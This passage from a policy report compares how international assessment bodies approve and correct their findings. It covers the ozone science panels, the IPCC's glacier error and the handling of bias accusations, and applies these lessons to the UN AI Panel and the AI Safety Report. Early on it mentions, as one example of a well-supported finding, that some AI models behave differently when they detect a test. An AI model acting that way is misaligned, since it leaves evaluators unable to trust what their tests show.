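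Bayer and Crippa include AI among the technical fields in which international organisations depend heavily on information from states, so it is difficult to keep governments out entirely. That is a good reason to invite their written comments, since much of the improvement in IPCC summaries happens at that stage, but a weaker reason to give each government a veto. Approval would also take time, and while an annual report could perhaps allow for a round of comments, two weeks of revision and a week of meetings, a brief about a recent incident could not.

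Even so, a sentence about AI risk that both the United States and China had accepted would be useful, because diplomats could start a negotiation from it without first arguing about the facts. Governments could try approving only a short list of well-supported findings, for example that some models behave differently when they detect a test, and leave the uncertain questions to the experts. The panel would need to publish the experts' draft on the same day as the approved list, marking every change and naming each government that asked for a deletion. A country could still block a sentence, but readers could see the sentence and who had objected to it.

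## Publishing without government approval

The scientists who advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol have never needed governments to approve their summary, and the two AI bodies now publish in much the same way. The ozone treaty is their most encouraging precedent, but its success is weaker evidence for this method than it seems, because ozone was an easier problem in several ways.

### How the ozone scientists finish a report

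A few co-chairs plan each ozone science report with an international steering group of researchers, and choose its authors. Authors and reviewers then meet to settle their disagreements and make the final decisions on the executive summary. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1998), co-published by the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, reports that in one round, 124 scientists reviewed the chapters by mail, and 73 people then met, decided the final changes and wrote the summary.

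Governments are involved in other ways. NASA and Britain's environment department were among the publishers of the 1989 assessment, and both of its co-chairs worked for US agencies. But the co-chairs took part as scientists, and no government delegation had a vote on the text.

The finished report goes to a working group that is open to all the treaty's parties and prepares proposals for their formal meetings. According to a 2000 profile by United Nations System-Wide Earthwatch, *Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol*, this group cannot change the experts' reports. Delegates negotiate only over how to respond to them.

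### The 1989 assessment and the London phase-out

In the original Montreal Protocol of 1987, developed countries agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Researchers soon had strong evidence that CFCs and halons had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, so governments needed to know whether halving CFC use was enough.

The first formal science panel produced the *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), published by the World Meteorological Organization and others. The panel wrote it between January and June 1989, and 43 scientists from 14 countries met to review it in July. The panel estimated how much chlorine the atmosphere would contain in 2060 under different emission cuts. The atmosphere contained about 3 parts per billion in 1989, and the ozone hole had begun to form when the level was 1.5 to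 2.

| Assumption about emissions | Chlorine in 2060 (parts per billion) |
|---|---|
| Production of the main CFCs and halons stays at the 1985 level | 9.2 |
| Countries halve them by 2000, while other chlorine compounds increase | 7.2 |
| Countries cut them by 95% by 2000, while other chlorine compounds increase | 5.4 |
| Countries cut them by 95%, and carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform stay at 1985 levels in the air | 3.6 |
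| Countries end emissions of all these chemicals, and of a common CFC substitute, by 2000 | 1.9 |

Halving CFCs would therefore still let chlorine more than double. Even a 95% cut would not lower chlorine while two industrial solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, kept building up. The fourth scenario also assumed that no chlorine-based substitutes would replace CFCs, so the solvents explain only part of the difference between 5.4 and 3.6. The scientists wrote that a complete phase-out of CFCs, halons and both solvents was "one of a limited number of approaches" that could bring Antarctic ozone close to its natural state, but they did not recommend a ban.

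Six weeks after the review meeting, delegates from 29 parties and 18 other countries met in Nairobi. The UN Environment Programme's *Final Report* (1989) of the meeting records that the chairs of the four expert panels presented their findings and answered questions. Delegates then went point by point through a separate synthesis of the four reports. They could amend it, but the meeting's chair insisted that every amendment stem from the panels' own reports. The amended synthesis kept the main finding, a warning that chlorine would at least double even if every country obeyed the Protocol.

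UNEP had planned to send out the draft synthesis about six weeks ahead, in one language, and several delegations complained that they had not had a chance to study the full reports (UNEP 1989). Only two experts from developing countries had worked on the economics report. Some delegations entered a reservation against it, arguing that substitutes cost much more than CFCs and that poor countries would bear a heavy share of the cost of a problem they had not caused. The science panel calculated that if developing countries used everything the Protocol allowed them, their emissions would exceed the world's total at the time. Some of those countries called this scenario extremely unrealistic.

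The meeting's record included these objections, but the experts' reports did not change. If governments had needed to approve the reports by consensus, any of these delegations could have delayed one. The treaty's secretariat later claimed, in a passage quoted by United Nations System-Wide Earthwatch, that no meeting had ever disputed the panels' "scientific or technical consensus". That claim is slightly overstated, given the reservation about the economics, but the disputes at Nairobi were mostly about costs and fairness.

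Governments bargained over the cuts separately. UNEP's head proposed ending CFC production by 2000. Some delegations wanted to go faster, others opposed intermediate targets, and one worried about halons in nuclear power plants and submarines. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. They also set end dates for carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform and approved a $240 million fund, according to the history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*. The decision on the new dates, reproduced in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), cites the expert assessments as its basis.

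That citation exaggerates the assessment's influence on CFCs. Governments had resolved at Helsinki in May 1989 to phase them out by 2000, two months before the scientists finished. Earlier research, including the discovery of the ozone hole, must have mattered more. The assessment probably had more effect on the two solvents, since governments had promised at Helsinki only to control and reduce such chemicals as soon as feasible. Its effect on the solvents mattered a good deal. *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (Albritton and Kuijpers, 1999) reports that the total amount of ozone-depleting gas in the lower atmosphere peaked in about 1994, and that the fall in chlorine came largely from methyl chloroform.

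### Whether the method caused the success

Scientists had already published international assessments of ozone without government approval. The chronology in WMO (1998) lists one from 1981 and one from 1985, but the Vienna Convention of 1985 required no cuts. Independent science was therefore not enough by itself to bring about cuts, and several other conditions changed or were already favourable.

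The CFC industry was small enough to organise. In 1989, fifteen producers from around the world jointly sponsored a study of substitutes, and the science panel drew on it heavily for one of the four chapters in its report. Many uses of CFCs were also easy to give up. Albritton and Kuijpers note that more than half of CFC production had once gone into "lower-value" products such as aerosol sprays, noisemakers and toys. By 1992 the technology panel, many of whose members came from industry, had identified enough substitutes to end nearly all CFC use by 1995–97.

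The substitutes were only partly luck, however. They cost more than CFCs, so companies had little reason to develop them until governments restricted CFCs. Objectors at Nairobi made the same point as a complaint. The assessments helped to justify the restrictions, so they deserve some credit for the substitutes too.

Methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, offers a rough test because the same treaty and science panel covered it. Its phase-out dragged on for years because users had no substitute they accepted, which suggests that substitutes mattered more than how scientists approved their summary. The scientists' independence was still useful, because in 1998, a year after governments had tightened the rules on methyl bromide, they could cut their estimate of its damage by a third without negotiating the change with anyone.

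The question was also unusually narrow. Scientists could calculate the chlorine concentration that each proposal at Nairobi would produce, so delegates could see what each one would achieve. AI has no equivalent number. The parties also already had a treaty that let them bring forward the dates for listed chemicals without a new round of ratification, and the London adjustments took effect within nine months.

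The method did little to win over the countries that felt left out. China and India attended the Nairobi meeting as non-members and joined the treaty in 1991 and 1992, after the London meeting had created the fund. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply. The fund and the extra time seem to have persuaded them, rather than a say in the wording of the science. At Nairobi, several developing countries had asked for a veto over decisions that affected them, not over the experts' findings. A veto over decisions is better because it lets a country refuse a burden without having to dispute the science.

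Publishing without approval therefore probably saved time and kept political objections out of the text. But other factors also helped save the ozone layer, and the effect of skipping approval can't be separated from theirs. Comparing ozone with climate change doesn't help much, since fossil fuels would be harder to replace than CFCs regardless of how the scientific reports were approved.

### Government nominees and the AI Safety Report

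Governments see drafts of the AI Safety Report more regularly than they see drafts of the ozone scientists' assessments. Under the UK government's rules for the first report, the advisory panel of government nominees met at least twice during the writing, and Bengio chaired. He and the secretariat had to look for consensus before he used his final say. Members then saw a near-final version and could ask to have a dissent printed, as Ireland's nominee did.

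For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the nominees' role as "technical feedback only". Outside specialists see the early drafts. The nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then receive a consolidated draft, and the writers use comments where they think it appropriate. This account does not mention a right to printed dissent. If the nominees still have that right, the project should say so, because it is the only formal power that distinguishes a government's nominee from a company's reviewer.

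Governments learn the findings early and can correct mistakes about their own countries. They also have someone at home who knows the report well, since the UK government expects members to promote the report's findings in their own countries. The main danger is that governments could privately pressure the writers, and outsiders can't check for this while the comments remain secret.

The arrangement commits governments to very little. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, but Brazil nominated a university professor, who cannot speak for the Brazilian state. The 2026 edition's list of countries and organisations with nominees includes China, India and Saudi Arabia but not the United States. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

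Two ministers gave the report some political weight by writing forewords. One of them, India's Ashwini Vaishnaw, called fair access to computing power and data "essential", along with responsible openness of AI models. This is a policy position, and the report itself makes no policy recommendations. Including it does no harm, because it appears under a minister's name and readers can tell it apart from the findings.

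### How governments negotiated the UN panel's independence

The UN first considered a design with closer ties to states. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes the first draft of the resolution, dated March 2025, which proposed an advisory committee of 40 people elected by the General Assembly and an expert committee of 20 appointed by the Secretary-General. States would have chosen the advisory committee's members, although those members would have served in a personal capacity. The August 2025 resolution instead created a single panel of 40 experts.

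Developing countries wanted a loose link to governments, and richer states opposed it. This account comes from Oweke, who negotiated for one side, and a European diplomat might describe it differently. Both positions made sense. Most leading AI laboratories and many of the best-known researchers are in rich countries or China, so their ideas will reach an expert panel whether or not governments have a formal role. Countries without such laboratories or researchers have fewer ways to be heard. Delegates at Nairobi complained about much the same thing in 1989.

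A formal channel might still have disappointed the countries that asked for it. The United States, China and Russia could have used it too, and large, well-staffed delegations tend to do best at the IPCC's approval sessions. Including more experts from developing countries and funding their research would probably help more.

The compromise left power unusually concentrated. According to Oweke, the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must both write its rules and apply them, jobs that the IPCC and IPBES keep separate. A government that distrusts the rules can therefore appeal only to the people who wrote them.

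The panel is now as independent as the ozone scientists were, but it has no treaty to advise. It presented its first report at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, which the United Nations describes as having no regulatory or enforcement role. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), the conference ended with a call for an inclusive, beneficial and collaborative system of global AI governance. Delegates did not need the report's findings to agree to that. When the parties to the ozone treaty met in London in 1990, they were considering a list of chemicals and dates, and the scientists' figures bore directly on both.

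Language is also still a barrier, though a lower one than in 1989. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers its executive summary in all six official UN languages, but its web page has the full report only in English and French. A delegate who works in Arabic or Spanish therefore cannot check the summary against the full report in that language.

### Between full approval and none

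Governments could have a formal role without having a veto over each sentence. The options differ mainly in whether governments can change the experts' text.

| Option | What governments gain | What they can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Dissenting footnotes | A visible objection beside the finding | The finding's authority, but not its wording |
| Amendments by two-thirds vote | A text that most of them support | The finding itself, even if the experts object |
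| A resolution that welcomes the report | A public way to accept or snub it | Its standing after publication |
| A published response | A chance to dispute findings and explain their plans | Public understanding, if the response is misleading |
| Two separate assessments | One report they approve, beside one they don't | The approved report, and the other if they play them off against each other |
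| A separate synthesis | Agreed facts for a negotiation | The synthesis, while the original stands |

Morse and colleagues proposed the most detailed compromise. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 member states for three-year terms, with seats for each region and, by custom, for the leading AI countries. Independent experts would write the annual report. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, much as states attach reservations to a treaty. The council could also amend the wording if two thirds of its members agreed, and it would approve the final report by consensus or, failing that, by the same majority.

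The footnotes are the best part of this plan because they let a government put its objection on record without deleting anything, and they show readers who objects. Unlike a treaty reservation, which exempts a country from an obligation, a footnote disputes a factual finding. Each footnote should therefore have to cite evidence, as a panel member's dissent does.

Amendments are more dangerous, because 27 of the 40 governments (two thirds) could rewrite a finding against the experts' wishes. IPCC authors can in practice prevent this. Any 14 governments could also refuse to approve the report. No single state would have a veto, which is a sensible answer to the IPCC's deadlocks, but a bloc of 14 is not hard to assemble. Morse and colleagues argue that countries will take more notice of a report they have had some power over. They are probably right, but a council limited to adding footnotes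 would achieve part of this benefit with much less risk.

Governments can formally welcome a report without changing its text. Pouget and colleagues note that General Assembly resolutions acknowledging the reports of the UN's committee on atomic radiation help legitimize them. At the 2018 climate summit, four countries refused to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, and the summit eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion" rather than the report itself. The climate talks work by consensus, but the General Assembly can vote, as it did on the UN AI Panel's members, so one or two hostile governments could not prevent a welcome there. The experts might still be tempted to soften a finding to win a larger majority.

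Publishing a response would require more of governments. In Britain, the independent Climate Change Committee reports every year on the country's progress on climate change, and the law requires the government to respond. For AI, each government could take the panel's dozen most important findings and state which it accepts, which it disputes and on what evidence, and what it intends to do. This would let governments comment last without changing the experts' text. Many would send bland replies, but even a bland reply would make it harder for a government to claim later that nobody had warned it. Small states might lack the staff to reply at all, so regional groups should be able to reply jointly.

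Pouget and colleagues wanted a scientist-led report alongside a government-steered one at the UN. They considered three possible hosts for the scientists' report: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council. They suggested linking the two reports through a written agreement, shared advisers and observers, but warned that linking them too closely could slow the scientists' report or draw it into disputes over the UN one.

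Experts lead both of the AI assessments that governments have built since then. Nobody has built one that governments would help write and would then find hard to disown. Because Bengio has a leading role in both existing assessments, a government that wants to discredit them can also do so by attacking him.

The Nairobi meeting suggests an easier way to supply the missing part. Governments at the Global Dialogue could draft their own short synthesis of the UN panel's report, under the 1989 rule that every amendment must stem from the experts' text. The panel's co-chairs could say publicly when they thought an amendment broke that rule. A bad synthesis would be embarrassing, but the full report would already be published, so anyone could compare the two. Time is the main obstacle. The Nairobi meeting lasted nine days and the Geneva Dialogue only two, so governments would need a preparatory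 session before they meet in New York in May 2027, and the panel would have to publish its next report several weeks before that.

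## Preventing and correcting errors

Some mistakes will get into print however a panel approves its text. The IPCC's best-known mistake appeared in its 2007 report on the impacts of climate change. The chapter on Asia stated that Himalayan glaciers were retreating faster than glaciers anywhere else, and that the likelihood of their disappearing by 2035 "and perhaps sooner" was "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. In the next sentence, it projected that their total area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

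### Where the 2035 date came from

*Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley, Kargel and colleagues, 2010), a letter to the journal *Science*, traced the paragraph to its sources. The IPCC had relied on a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 *New Scientist* news story about an unpublished study of Himalayan glaciers. That study gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance and did not compare them with glaciers elsewhere.

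The two areas probably came from a 1996 paper about all the world's glaciers and ice caps, which included a forecast for 2350. Somebody seems to have copied the year as 2035 and applied the figures to the Himalayas, where glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres. To vanish by 2035, the glaciers there would have had to lose ice 25 times as fast as they did between 1960 and 1999.

The IPCC already had better information. RealClimate (2010), a blog run by climate scientists, pointed out that the physical science volume of the same assessment contained a sound 45-page chapter on snow and ice by leading specialists. The Asia chapter relied on an outside source instead of that chapter. Georg Kaser, one of those specialists, was the first to discover the mistake, and he co-signed the letter to *Science*.

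### Why the paragraph survived review

The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) reconstructs what happened from the published review comments. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. Two of the twelve expert comments on the second draft pointed to the problem.

| Who commented | Comment | Authors' recorded response |
|---|---|---|
| David Saltz, Ben Gurion University | Asked how 100,000 square kilometres could be left if the glaciers were going to disappear | "Missed to clarify this one" |
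| Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | Doubted the claim for the large Karakoram glaciers, and cited research suggesting that they were growing | Could not get hold of the papers, but would consider them for the final version |
| Clair Hanson, IPCC support staff | Noted that the whole section had one reference | Added more references |
| Government of India, on the summary for policymakers | Called the conclusion "very drastic" and wanted a reference or a deletion | Removed the boxes and shortened the text on each region |

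The Indian government's comment probably helped keep the claim out of the summary for policymakers. But the claim stayed in the chapter and the technical summary, so the people who could have removed it there apparently never saw the objection. Governments check the summary for policymakers most carefully because they have to approve it, but this case shows that their scrutiny does little to protect the underlying report.

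The council blamed the authors for not considering the comments carefully, and the review editors for not making sure they did. IPCC rules already required authors to evaluate sources that had not been peer reviewed, and the council thought the authors had not done this properly for one such source. More comments would not necessarily have helped. The Asia chapter received 1,553 over the two drafts. But its first draft drew fewer than that of any other regional chapter except the one on small islands, even though most of the world's people live in Asia.

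### The first reaction and its cost

In November 2009, India's environment ministry published a report by a retired geologist, Vijay Kumar Raina, who found nothing unusual in the retreat of the country's glaciers. In the Guardian article *Pachauri Slams India's Glaciers Report*, Ramesh (2009) quoted the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, calling the minister's position "extremely arrogant". Pachauri complained that Raina's report lacked peer review and compared such statements to "school boy science". Oneindia (2010), citing *New Scientist*, reported that he also called the report "voodoo science".

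Pachauri had some reason to doubt Raina's report. Cogley and colleagues also thought it was mistaken, because it suggested that Himalayan glaciers were responding to the climate of up to 15,000 years ago. But Pachauri's complaint about peer review applied equally to the IPCC's own paragraph, as he could have seen by checking its only source.

An article in *Science* questioned the 2035 claim that same month, and the BBC did so on 5 December, two days before the Copenhagen climate summit opened (Common Dreams, 2010). The IPCC did not issue a statement until 20 January 2010. By then, critics were asking how early Pachauri had known about the error.

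The IPCC (2010) opened its statement by quoting a different passage on glaciers, which it called "robust, appropriate, and entirely consistent with the underlying science". It then acknowledged "poorly substantiated estimates" in a paragraph of a 938-page volume, and its leaders regretted "the poor application of well-established IPCC procedures". As the InterAcademy Council noted, they did not say whether the paragraph was wrong or whether they would publish a correction. The IPCC would have done more for its credibility by saying in one clear sentence that the date was false than by defending a passage nobody had attacked.

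IPCC leaders blamed the delay on a vacant communications post and poor contact with the report's working groups, which had since disbanded. The UN AI Panel could have the same problem, because all its members' terms end in February 2029 and someone will still have to take responsibility for their reports after that.

The delay turned a mistake about glaciers into an argument about the IPCC's leadership. Carbon Brief reports that the Greenpeace campaigner John Sauven and the journalist George Monbiot, who were both convinced that climate change is dangerous, called on Pachauri to resign. Governance Now's *Pachauri a climate evangelist, says Jairam* reports that India's environment minister said the country "cannot depend only on IPCC" and promised a national report on climate damage by November. Polls in the United States and Britain showed falling confidence in climate science, but hackers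 had released climate scientists' emails that same winter, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the glacier mistake.

### The Netherlands and the Dutch check

The same 2007 IPCC report contained a second, smaller mistake. It said that 55% of the Netherlands lay below sea level. The correct share was 26%, and another 29% was at risk from river floods. Press Herald reports that somebody combined the two figures when condensing a long report into a short one. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, a government body, had supplied the figure and took the blame. Stricter rules on campaign groups' reports would therefore not have prevented this mistake, but checking the figure against the original data would have.

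The Dutch environment minister then asked the same agency to check the eight regional chapters of the impacts report. The Dutch academy of sciences supervised the work, which was sensible because the agency had an interest in showing that its own mistake was unimportant. IPCC authors answered the agency's questions, and according to IISD (2010), the IPCC welcomed the result as confirmation of its key conclusions.

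The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010) reported several more mistakes after a five-month investigation, but none that would undermine the main conclusions on regional impacts. One was a projected 50–60% fall in the productivity of West African anchovy fisheries, which came from a misreading of the research. The investigation covered only one of the IPCC's three main volumes, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the others contained.

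The agency was more critical of the selection of findings. The summaries tended to single out the most important negative effects of climate change. Governments had agreed to this approach, but the agency wanted future summaries to cover the full range of effects. A summary that focuses on negative effects can leave readers with too dark a picture even if every sentence is accurate. This is also evidence against assuming that assessments always understate risks.

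### The InterAcademy Council's review

In March 2010, the UN Secretary-General and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council to review the IPCC's procedures, but not the science. A committee of twelve, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro, met three times between May and July. It held further meetings with experts in Brazil, China and the United States, put a questionnaire online and received comments from more than 400 people. It also heard from critics of the IPCC such as John Christy and Roger Pielke Jr. Twelve outside experts reviewed its draft, and the report was ready by 30 August.

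The council completed its full review of the IPCC quickly, given the organisation's size. The UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies, commissioned the review under a $950,000 contract, which a hostile reader could hold against it. The council also kept its draft and the reviewers' comments confidential, so outsiders know less about how it handled those comments than about how the IPCC handled the ones on glaciers.

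The committee found that the IPCC's assessment process had been "successful overall" but that its management had barely changed since 1988. The IPCC adopted some, but not all, of the committee's main recommendations.

| Recommendation | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|
| Create an executive committee to act between plenary sessions, with three independent members | Created one in 2011, but from its own elected leaders |
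| Appoint a senior scientist as executive director | Did not create the post |
| Limit the chair to one assessment | Agreed to limit future chairs, while Pachauri stayed until 2015 |
| Adopt a conflict-of-interest policy | Adopted one in 2011 |
| Have review editors list the most serious comments, and stop replying to editorial ones | Still has authors answer every comment |
| Adopt a communications strategy, with rules on who may speak for the IPCC | Adopted one in 2012 |

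Governments and IPCC leaders were more willing to accept new rules than to share power with outsiders. The lack of independent members matters most when the IPCC has to judge a complaint about its own work. The committee noted that review could not be truly independent while the co-chairs responsible for a report chose its review editors. It pointed to the US National Research Council, where a separate group of about 30 academy members oversees report reviews.

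The committee also criticized the impacts summary for attaching "high confidence" to some statements so vague that they were difficult to refute. This criticism applies directly to AI reports. A panel that writes that AI "may pose significant challenges" will never have to issue a correction, but a minister learns almost nothing from the sentence. Counting corrections is therefore a poor way to compare panels, since a panel with none may have avoided definite claims.

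### How the IPCC now handles an alleged error

The IPCC's bureau discussed a correction procedure in May 2010, and the chair submitted a proposal (IPCC, 2010) that October. Governments adopted the final version in Abu Dhabi in May 2011, sixteen months after the statement of regret, and amended it in 2013, as the IPCC (2013) text records. The procedure works as follows:

1. Anyone who suspects an error emails the IPCC with their name, organisation and country, and the chapter, page and line in question.
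2. The IPCC decides whether the complaint is of the right kind. According to the fact sheet by the IPCC (2024), it must concern a mistake of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided with the information available at the time.
3. The co-chairs of the working group concerned consult the chapter's lead authors and judge whether the text is wrong.
4. If it is, the IPCC publishes a correction, known as an erratum, on the report's web page.

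The executive committee oversees the process. The definition in the second step is the most useful part because it stops people from using corrections to reopen old arguments. The glacier date and the Dutch figure both meet the definition. The sea-level range of 2007 doesn't, because the report stated what the range left out, and neither does a finding that later research overturned. The third step is the weak one because the judges are the people who wrote the text or elected leaders who work closely with them. An outside member could at least see the complaints the judges reject.

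### One million threatened species

People also call a number an error when they dislike the assumptions behind it. In 2019 IPBES reported that about one million species of animals and plants were threatened with extinction. The Red List, the main international register of threatened species, then listed fewer than 30,000. Purvis writes in *How did IPBES Estimate '1 Million Species At Risk of Extinction'* that scientists have named only about 1.7 million species. Scientists have therefore not described most of the million.

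IPBES based its calculation on an estimate of 8.1 million animal and plant species, including 5.5 million insects. In the groups of species that specialists have assessed thoroughly, about 25% are threatened on average. The sparse data on insects suggested 10–15%, and IPBES used 10%.

- Insects: 5.5 million × 10% = 550,000
- Other animals and plants: 2.6 million × 25% = 650,000
- Total: 1.2 million, which IPBES rounded down to 1 million

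Anyone can now test the assumptions. If 15% of insects are threatened, the total rises to almost 1.5 million, and if only 5% are, it falls to about 925,000. The total number of species matters more, because halving it halves the estimate. STEP, an Australian conservation group, gives the same calculation but describes insects as three quarters of all species, when 5.5 million is closer to two thirds. The discrepancy makes little difference, since using three quarters would give about 1.1 million threatened species.

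STEP questioned whether an exercise with such broad assumptions was meaningful. *U.N. Says 1 Million Species Will Go Extinct*, an article in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, objected that estimating extinctions from lost habitat considerably overstates them. That is a serious scientific argument, but it applies to a different IPBES figure, the 500,000 land species that lack enough habitat to survive in the long term. IPBES based the million on the share of species that are threatened. The headline also changed "threatened" to "will go extinct", though IPBES had described a risk that action could reduce.

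Andy Purvis, one of the lead authors, answered critics on the websites of IPBES and his employer, the Natural History Museum in London. He explained how the percentages were calculated and acknowledged the assessment's limitations. He also pointed to more than 15,000 review comments, and wrote that opinion writers who thought they had found a fatal flaw after an hour's search were "more likely to be deluded than right". The number of comments is a weak defence, as the Asia chapter shows, and the insult was as unhelpful as Pachauri's. Explaining the calculation was a much better answer, because a critic then has to dispute a particular assumption and show how much it changes the total.

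Readers could not have told from the headlines that the glacier date was false and the species figure defensible. A panel should print the inputs and the calculation beside any number likely to reach a headline. Trying to do this for the 2035 date would have shown the IPCC authors that they had no calculation behind it.

### Tracing a claim in the UN AI Panel's report

The executive summary of the UN AI Panel's preliminary report has no reference numbers, so readers can't tell which source supports a claim. One of its claims is that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The most likely source in the reference list is a study by David Autor and colleagues, which found that about 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. If that is the source, the panel has the year wrong. The five-year difference doesn't affect the argument, but it is the same kind of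 slip as writing 2035 for 2350.

The reference list has other duplicates besides the repeated entries for the AI Safety Report and the article on medical translation. At least 37 works appear more than once, so the 386 numbered entries cover at most 344 works. A Council of Europe guidance note on generative AI is listed four times, and a Cambridge report on AI toys three times. One study of flattering chatbots appears twice in a row, as 130 and 131. Two entries for papers on health care in African languages have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one must be wrong.

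Separate drafting groups probably supplied their own reference lists, and nobody merged them properly in the rush to publish. The duplicates can make the evidence look broader than it is, because a reader who sees two citation numbers after a claim will expect two sources. They also make corrections harder. If the Council of Europe revised its note, an editor would have to find every sentence that cited any of the note's four numbers.

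Citing different versions of one work causes a similar problem. The panel cites an experiment on AI and school mathematics as both a 2024 working paper and a 2025 journal article. It cites the 2026 AI Safety Report through both the project's website and a preprint server. If the writers corrected only one copy, the panel's two references would lead to different texts. The panel also cites a web page of test results that METR updates as new models appear, so a reader who follows the link next year won't see the figures the panel saw. Every reference to such a page needs an archived copy.

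### Mistakes, outdated findings and disputed judgements

An AI report may be out of date before it is published, whereas a climate report can go several years without much revision. The latest precisely dated source in the preliminary report is from 1 June 2026, a month before publication. At the doubling rate the panel cites, AI will be able to complete tasks about three to seven times as long by the time the next annual report is due. If an AI panel corrected only avoidable mistakes, as the IPCC does, it would leave many outdated statements in its reports.

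| What is wrong | Example | What the panel should do |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake: the authors could have known better at the time | The 2035 glacier date | Correct the text, keep the old wording visible, and give the date and the reason |
| An outdated finding: it was sound, but newer evidence has changed the picture | A figure for the longest task AI can complete | Leave the text, and add a dated note with the new evidence |
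| A disputed judgement: informed people read the same evidence differently | The 10% that IPBES assumed for insects | Leave the text, link to the objection and the reply, and reconsider at the next edition |

Authors may prefer to call a mistake outdated to avoid embarrassment. Critics will call a judgement they dislike a mistake, and a company could declare an unwelcome finding outdated based on tests it has not published. To settle such cases, a panel has to print the date after which it considered no new evidence, so that anyone can ask what a careful author could have known on that day. Evidence that outsiders cannot inspect should not be enough to mark a published finding as outdated.

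Neither AI body yet makes these distinctions clear. If a sentence from one edition of the AI Safety Report is missing from the next, readers can't tell whether the writers found it false, outdated or less important. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises to update its report "progressively throughout the year" and accepts that a snapshot of a fast-moving field "requires a commitment to revision". It lists thematic briefs and input from the Global Dialogue as next steps, but not a way to report mistakes or a rule for marking corrections.

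The panel could adopt the IPCC's procedure with a few changes. It could acknowledge each complaint within three working days and decide on it within a month. Somebody outside the panel should help decide, and the panel should publish the complaints it rejects, with its reasons. Each version of a report needs a number, a date and a list of changes, and old versions should stay online. When the panel corrects a claim, it also has to correct the translations, briefs and press releases that repeat it, just as the IPCC had to remove the glacier date from both the chapter and the technical summary. The secretariat should remain responsible for corrections after the members' terms end, with a few former members available to answer questions.

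The reference list would be a good place to start. An editor could merge the duplicates and check the doubtful entries in a few days, and the panel could publish the result as a new numbered version before anyone finds a more serious mistake.

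## Responding to accusations of bias and to states that leave

Correcting a mistake doesn't satisfy a critic who thinks the authors made it on purpose. Critics of assessment bodies usually make one of three accusations: that somebody altered the text for political ends, that the experts all share an outlook, or that the body's leaders are campaigners. Testing each accusation takes different evidence. Comparing drafts can show whether and when a text changed, but it can't reveal an assumption that all the authors shared from the start, or show whether a chair's speeches have affected the findings.

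### A chapter revised after governments had accepted it

In November 1995, governments met in Madrid to approve the summary of the IPCC's second report on climate science. They agreed that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate", a stronger claim than the IPCC had made before. The evidence for it was in chapter 8, whose lead author was Ben Santer of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Governments formally accepted the chapter in Madrid, but Santer revised it again before publication.

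The following May, an industry lobby group called the Global Climate Coalition sent journalists and politicians a nine-page comparison of the October draft and the published chapter, and accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing". Under IPCC rules, governments approve a summary line by line to confirm that it is consistent with the chapters they have accepted. The Global Climate Coalition (1996) argued that the authors had instead changed a chapter to suit the summary. RealClimate reports that a trade newspaper and the *Washington Times* repeated the allegation within weeks.

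It reached a much larger audience in June, when the *Wall Street Journal* printed Frederick Seitz's *A Major Deception on Global Warming* (1996). Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, quoted several deleted sentences, including one stating that no study had positively attributed any of the observed change to human causes. Edwards and Schneider recount in *The 1995 IPCC Report* that Seitz alleged the IPCC authors had violated both normal peer review and the IPCC's own procedures, and that he held Santer responsible.

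Santer replied that the draft had contained two summaries, one at each end of the chapter. Reviewers had complained about the repetition, so he removed the second and moved about half its content into the chapter's last section. In an account on RealClimate, he added that the remaining summary still discussed the uncertainties at length. John Houghton, who co-chaired the working group, said the rewrite had "improved the science", according to CEI's *Hot Politics*, a critical account from a free-market campaign group. American scientific societies defended Santer in an *Open Letter to Ben Santer*, which accused Seitz of attacking scientists to divert attention from their evidence.

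Santer did not break the rules, because the rules then in force did not cover changes between acceptance and publication. But his critics had found a real gap in them. Before the Madrid meeting, the US State Department had written to Houghton asking that authors amend their chapters in light of the discussion there. A suspicious reader could therefore see a government request, then a government meeting, then deletions. Santer's explanation accounts for the missing section, but if half of its content moved elsewhere, the other half was cut, and the IPCC had published no list of what was cut.

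Later research strongly supported the finding of human influence, which vindicates the scientists' judgement but not necessarily their handling of the revision. In 1999 the IPCC changed its procedures. Apart from minor editing, authors may now alter an accepted chapter only to make it consistent with the approved summary, and they must list the changes in writing, which addresses the accusation of secrecy. But the rule formally allows what the coalition had complained about, which is changing a chapter to match what governments approved. An AI body that publishes without government approval avoids this problem, but it still needs to show what it changed after outside reviewers last saw the text.

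### The leaked emails of 2009

In November 2009, hackers published more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. The unit compiled one of the main records of global temperature, and several of its scientists had written for the IPCC. Critics could now read what a group of authors said to each other in private, instead of having to compare drafts.

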